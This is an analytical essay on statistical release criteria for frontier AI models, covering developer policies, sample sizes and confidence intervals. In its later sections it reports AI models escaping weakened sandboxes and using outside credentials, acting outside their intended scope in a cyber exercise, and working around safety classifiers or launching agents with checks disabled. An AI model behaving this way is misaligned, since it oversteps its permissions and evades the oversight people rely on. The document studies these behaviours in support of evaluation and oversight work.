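| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No | Strong arguments and regular risk reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Tests with indicative thresholds, then holistic judgement |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published framework that the developer follows |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Published safety procedures |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluation with state-of-the-art methods |
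| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | Risk tiers, safety margins, large enough samples |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | Measures of uncertainty |

In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST recommends testing methods that include measures of uncertainty, but deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. NIST's 2026 statistical report gives testers a way to calculate the uncertainty in their results. Neither document sets criteria for when a developer should release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is also voluntary, and its brief on thresholds focuses on which kind of threshold to choose.

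Voluntary standards can still acquire some legal weight. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and accepted industry practices. If NIST or an international body published a standard for pass-or-fail safety tests, with required error rates and rules for reruns, developers would have to explain how they had taken it into account. A developer that said it followed a particular statistical standard would also have to follow it.

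### Why developers prefer judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had more fixed rules. It called for evaluations specified in advance, assessments every three months, elicitation with 1% of the computing power, and a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic removed or loosened all of these in October 2024 and gave its reasons in the policy's record of changes.

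Anthropic's main reason was that tests go out of date. It wrote that its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical. A fixed test might also miss a new danger or stop a model that was still far from the real threshold. The three-month schedule had led teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving their methods. Anthropic also judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

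OpenAI sees strict safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a system is safe, as a long-term goal. It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It also wants its experts to consider whether an evaluation was sound before they accept the score. That is reasonable, since a broken task or weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe however many trials developers run.

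A fixed rule can also be a poor guide to what a company will do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, although readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself to it.

### Can outsiders check an unstated rule?

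Critics reply that outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed a rule it never stated. Suppose a model succeeds on three of 100 dangerous tasks and the company releases it. If the published rule required the 95% upper bound on the success rate to be below 5%, the release broke it, because the bound is about 7.6%. If the rule required the observed rate to be below 5%, the company followed it. If the company promised only to use its judgement, the result can't show a breach.

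Anthropic's record supports the critics. When it reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It could identify the missed deadline and the missing buffer because the policy gave numbers for both.

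Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The late evaluation suggests that the deadline was too rigid, since the extra days went into better elicitation. Removing the numerical buffer is harder to justify. If a company cannot establish a required margin, its tests are weaker than its policy assumed. Without the number, the policy reflects more accurately what the tests can do, but it no longer contains the requirement that revealed their weakness.

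Anthropic's arguments are much stronger against fixing the tests years in advance than against fixing the error rates. A framework could leave the choice of tests open and still require the developer to record, before each test begins, the limit, the number of trials, the accepted false-pass rate and what happens after a failure. When a better test became available, the developer would replace the tasks and calculate a new cut-off under the same rule. The board would approve the rule once instead of approving every test.

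Such a rule would cover only part of the evidence. Testers can calculate a false-pass rate for 500 independent attempts at a set of tasks, but not for a panel of experts who discuss whether a model could help build a weapon. A published figure of 95% confidence could also mislead readers if the main uncertainty came from weak attempts to elicit the model's abilities or from a model that recognised the test. A developer could apply the statistical rule to each test with countable results and explain separately why experts confirmed or overruled the result, so that readers could see how often judgement had turned a failure into a pass.

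Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It writes that letting developers decide how to evaluate thresholds is a problem because they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily until governments set this up.

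Anthropic's policy already provides for outside experts to review its risk reports, including the strength of the analysis and any disagreement with the main claims. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted version. They could ask for the sample sizes and error rates that the policy leaves out. But Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version omits information important for judging the risk. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

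## What statistics do developers report when they release a model?

Release reports contain many percentages and verdicts, but seldom the counts needed to check the verdicts against the percentages. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. It is probably the rate in the Claude 2 model card, one of the nine documents, which reports four harmful cases in 328 prompts. None of the nine gave the correlation between trials. The selection is small, and Kaur plans a fuller audit.

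Without trial counts, a reader can't tell whether a 3% failure rate came from 100 trials or 10,000, so they can't check whether its upper confidence bound is within a 5% limit.

Developers publish most of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from its models over a period of months. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report's security findings.

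### The sandbox comparison

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and a more restricted version of the same model on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

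These figures probably come from Siren, a test that *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described two weeks later. Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before deployment. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox around the first protects real systems.

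If each model ran 1,700 scenarios once, the published percentages correspond to roughly these counts and exact two-sided intervals:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside resources | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 663 | 39% | 36.7% to 41.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 56 | 3.3% | 2.5% to 4.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 53 | 3.1% | 2.3% to 4.1% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is far too large to be chance. Independent samples of about 20 scenarios per model would be enough to detect it with 80% power. The gap between the newer models is about three scenarios in 1,700. For two independent samples with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials per model needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power is about

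n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 3.1% and 3.3%, this comes to about 120,000 scenarios per model, 70 times as many as Siren has. With 1,700 per model, a test would detect a true difference of this size only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would report a difference between two identical models. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 per agent run, 120,000 scenarios would cost $600,000 to $1.8 million per model.

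If both models ran the same scenarios and their results differed on only 1% of them, the paired formula would require about 20,000 scenarios, still more than ten times the size of Siren.

A release decision may not require that comparison. A developer with a 5% limit could pass both newer models, since both intervals lie below 5%. With a 3% limit, both results would be inconclusive.

The intervals assume that scenarios are independent, but about 65 scenarios share each kind of sandbox. If results within the same kind of sandbox had a correlation of 0.1, 1,700 scenarios would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones. The margin of error for Mythos 5.2 would then grow from about 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, but the gap between it and Mythos 5 would still be clear.

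### Three rates from one test

Siren separates three events: the model reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, it uses what it finds there, and it does so without reasonable authorisation. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but that their rate of unauthorised use was 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, a French report on the test, gives the same range for the recent models and the same figure for Mythos 5.

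With a 2% limit on the observed rate, Mythos 5.2 would fail on reaching outside, fail on using outside resources (3.1%), and pass on unauthorised use. A developer has to choose which event to count before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever definition the model passes. There are reasonable arguments for each definition. A model that only looks outside may do no harm, but a developer who relies on the sandbox to contain it would want to know that it looked.

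The third definition also depends most on the grader, who has to decide what counts as reasonable authorisation. If 1,700 scenarios contained ten cases of unauthorised use (0.6%), a grader who wrongly flagged 1% of the other scenarios would add about 17 false cases and raise the measured rate to 1.6%. That error alone could account for the whole range among the recent models.

Anthropic also tested ways to prevent the behaviour. When the system prompt described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report a lack of permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. With this and two other measures combined, the rate of unauthorised use was 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model ran all 1,700 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the true rate for a model that scored 0% is about 0.18%. The 0.1% for Mythos 5 would be one or two cases, too few to show that its true rate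 was higher than the others'.

杨 notes Anthropic's warning that these rates come from a particular test environment and are not the probability of the same behaviour in real use. That probability would depend on how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses and how often there is something useful outside the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe the test as a way to identify worrying behaviour and decide what to address, which is a looser use than passing or failing a model at a fixed threshold.

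### What a reader can do with exact counts

Some published results include enough information for an outsider to check them. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, models try to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. These percentages correspond to 1,638 or 1,639 vulnerabilities for Mythos 5.2 and 1,487 for Opus 5.5. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6.0 to 10.6 if the vulnerabilities are independent.

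The denominator also lets readers see how the choice of measure changes the impression. Pogorelec correctly reports a 10.2% relative increase in the share found, but the share missed fell from 18.7% to 10.4%, a relative drop of 44%. In a capability gate, where finding more vulnerabilities is the danger, the two figures could suggest very different amounts of progress.

Another result in the same article lacks a sample size. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The 95% interval would run from 0.4% to 64% if that was one bug in six, but from 14% to 20% if it was 100 in 600.

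Exact counts are useful even when the test is small. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The observed rate is 21%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%.

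This was an incident review, not a release gate, but the count would be enough to decide the result under many possible gates. If the limit were 5%, even the lower end of the interval would exceed it, so 43 runs would be plenty to justify a stop. But the interval applies only to exercises like this one. If all 43 runs used the same challenge, they give little information about how the model behaves on others.

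The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of runs. *Section 4a*, another part of the online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit with 2,300 sessions, two for each of about 1,150 scenarios. If a behaviour never appeared, a tester who treated the sessions as independent would report a 95% upper bound of 0.13%. Counting each scenario once gives 0.26%, which is safer because two sessions of the same scenario may produce the same result.

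### Small studies with human participants

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, ideally by comparing people with and without access to the model. The participants are often specialists who spend hours or days on the trial, so the samples are small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise Anthropic used to assess Mythos 5.2 for biological risk. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The exact 95% confidence intervals for those shares are 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%.

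These intervals are probably too narrow, because participants worked in teams. Teammates saw the same model output and likely formed similar opinions of it. If they worked in pairs, there were only eight independent groups per scenario.

A more basic problem is that the participants were estimating what would have happened without the model. Graders made similar estimates, judging that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both groups could be wrong in the same direction, and adding more people would not correct that. A trial with a control group would measure the difference directly, but 16 people in each group would be far too few for a strict gate. If 10% succeeded without the model and the model made no difference, a trial of that size would have 80% power to rule out only increases of about 26 percentage points or more.

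Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, its second threshold for chemical and biological capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model at this level as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the assessors found the model often misjudged what was new or technically important. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold.

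Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have led to the opposite decision. Without that number, a reader can't calculate the chance of a false pass. The best score in a small group also doesn't reliably show what the best users can achieve. If one participant in 50 could use the model to produce a feasible plan, a group of 16 people working alone would include no such participant 72% of the time, and all 32 participants would include none 52% of the time. The low scores are reassuring about typical users with this much time, but much less reassuring about a rare and determined expert.

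Participants also reported significant operational problems with the products and tools they used. These problems may have lowered the scores without reflecting any limit on the model's ability. An attacker who solved them could do better, which is another reason to leave a margin below the threshold.

### When judgement decides

Some of the most important verdicts rest on judgement rather than a count. In the September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but said it held this view with some uncertainty. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous public model, which was reasonable because they protect against part of the harm from a false pass. But "some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong, and a reader who considers a false pass 100 times as bad as a false stop would find either too high.

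Anthropic's August risk report raised its assessment of alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts harmfully) from very low to low, and the September card repeated that rating. The company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and the uncertainty they created; no test score had crossed a limit. Incidents can be better evidence than a benchmark result with no failures when they reveal a kind of failure that the benchmark did not cover, but the number found depends on how many runs people examined and how closely.

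Tests can also become too easy to support a verdict. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because models had saturated the best task-based tests, meaning that they scored close to the maximum. If a model solves all 50 tasks in a test, the 95% lower bound on its success rate for such tasks is 94%, but the result gives no upper limit on its ability to do harder tasks, and adding more tasks of the same difficulty would not provide one.

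According to the card for Mythos 5.1, testers asked a version of the model without safeguards to run simulated influence campaigns, and it scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets, and released the model.

Discounting a saturated test is statistically sound because, if harmless and dangerous models both reach the threshold, a high score does little to distinguish them. Such a test cannot show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. If the release gate assumes the model is over the limit, the developer would need a harder test, or another kind of evidence, before release.

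OpenAI took the stricter approach with Astra in August 2026, stopping some work on preliminary evidence before further evaluations confirmed a Critical level of cyber capability. A mistaken stop delays work for some time, but a mistaken decision to continue may be impossible to reverse. If the later evaluations had cleared Astra, however, they would have given it a second chance to pass, and readers would have needed to know whether OpenAI had set the rules for that second round in advance.

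A doubling in the rate of progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If the threshold applied to this speedup, Anthropic would be just below it using the central estimate and well above it using the upper end.

The two quantities may differ, because faster research inside a company does not necessarily speed up its models' progress by the same factor. Mowshowitz nevertheless objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The disagreement shows that a numerical limit settles little unless someone has specified whether the best estimate or an upper bound must stay below it.

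### Safeguards and monitoring after release

Safeguard tests usually measure how well a protection works while it is running. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a gap in this protection lasted until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report.

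A test of the classifiers alone could not have found that gap. If a classifier misses a share b of attacks while it is running, and a share c of attacks never reaches it, the total share that gets through is

c + (1 − c) · b

With b = 1% and c = 5%, the protection as a whole lets through about 6% of attacks. The developer could run a million attacks against the classifier and confirm the 1% figure very precisely, even though the overall rate is six times that. The contractors may have been much less likely than the public to attempt an attack, so c could have been small despite the large number of chats. To estimate c, a developer would have to send test attacks through every route people use to reach the model.

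The number of blocked requests is also weak evidence about a safeguard. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both could be true if the older classifiers had blocked many harmless requests. But if only 1% of the old blocks had stopped real attacks, the new classifiers could miss every one of those attacks and this would account for just one percentage point of the drop. To show that the safeguards are equally robust, Anthropic would need a separate test on attacks and a stated margin for an acceptable decline.

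Monitoring a model in use can provide far more trials than testing it before release. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). A single case would be 0.01% of 10,000 completions, so the company must have monitored more than that.

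How small this rate looks depends on the unit. If an agent produces 200 completions per session and the cases are spread evenly across sessions, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of sessions. If the cases are concentrated in a few sessions, the share would be much lower. The rate also counts only the cases the monitor caught.

### What a complete report would contain

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers some of these gaps. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should explain how a test relates to the threat, how they built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities and how the result affected their conclusion. They should also report the number of runs and the uncertainty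 in the score. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could meet it even if the test was too small to justify release.

Kaur asks for more statistics, in a template of 22 fields that a developer would complete for each type of harm. The fields include the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the replies per prompt, their correlation, an exact upper bound and a second bound that allows for correlation. The developer must also state the smallest difference it wanted to detect, the power to detect it and the success rate of the same procedure on a model known to be dangerous. A developer already has most of these numbers when it finishes a test. The template also asks for the success rate on acceptably safe models, or an upper bound on it, which is harder to obtain.

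Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users, tells outside researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. It also asks for tests that measure both harmful replies and excessive refusals. The two rates need separate limits, because a model that refused every request would pass any test that counted only harmful replies.

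A full statement for the sandbox test could fit in a few lines. Suppose Anthropic had set a 5% limit on the use of outside resources and a 5% false-pass rate, and had run each of 1,700 scenarios once. It could report 53 failures, a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.9%, the bound adjusted for the 26 kinds of sandbox, and the grader's error rates on a human-checked sample. Readers could then confirm that the model passed and see that the same result would not meet a 3% limit.

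A developer that publishes more numbers still has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card, although outside testers contributed to its risk assessments. Kaur wants independent checks of a test's design, and wants independent bodies to keep some prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. Kaur writes that METR, the UK institute and Anthropic have done more to check whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations than whether a test had enough trials.
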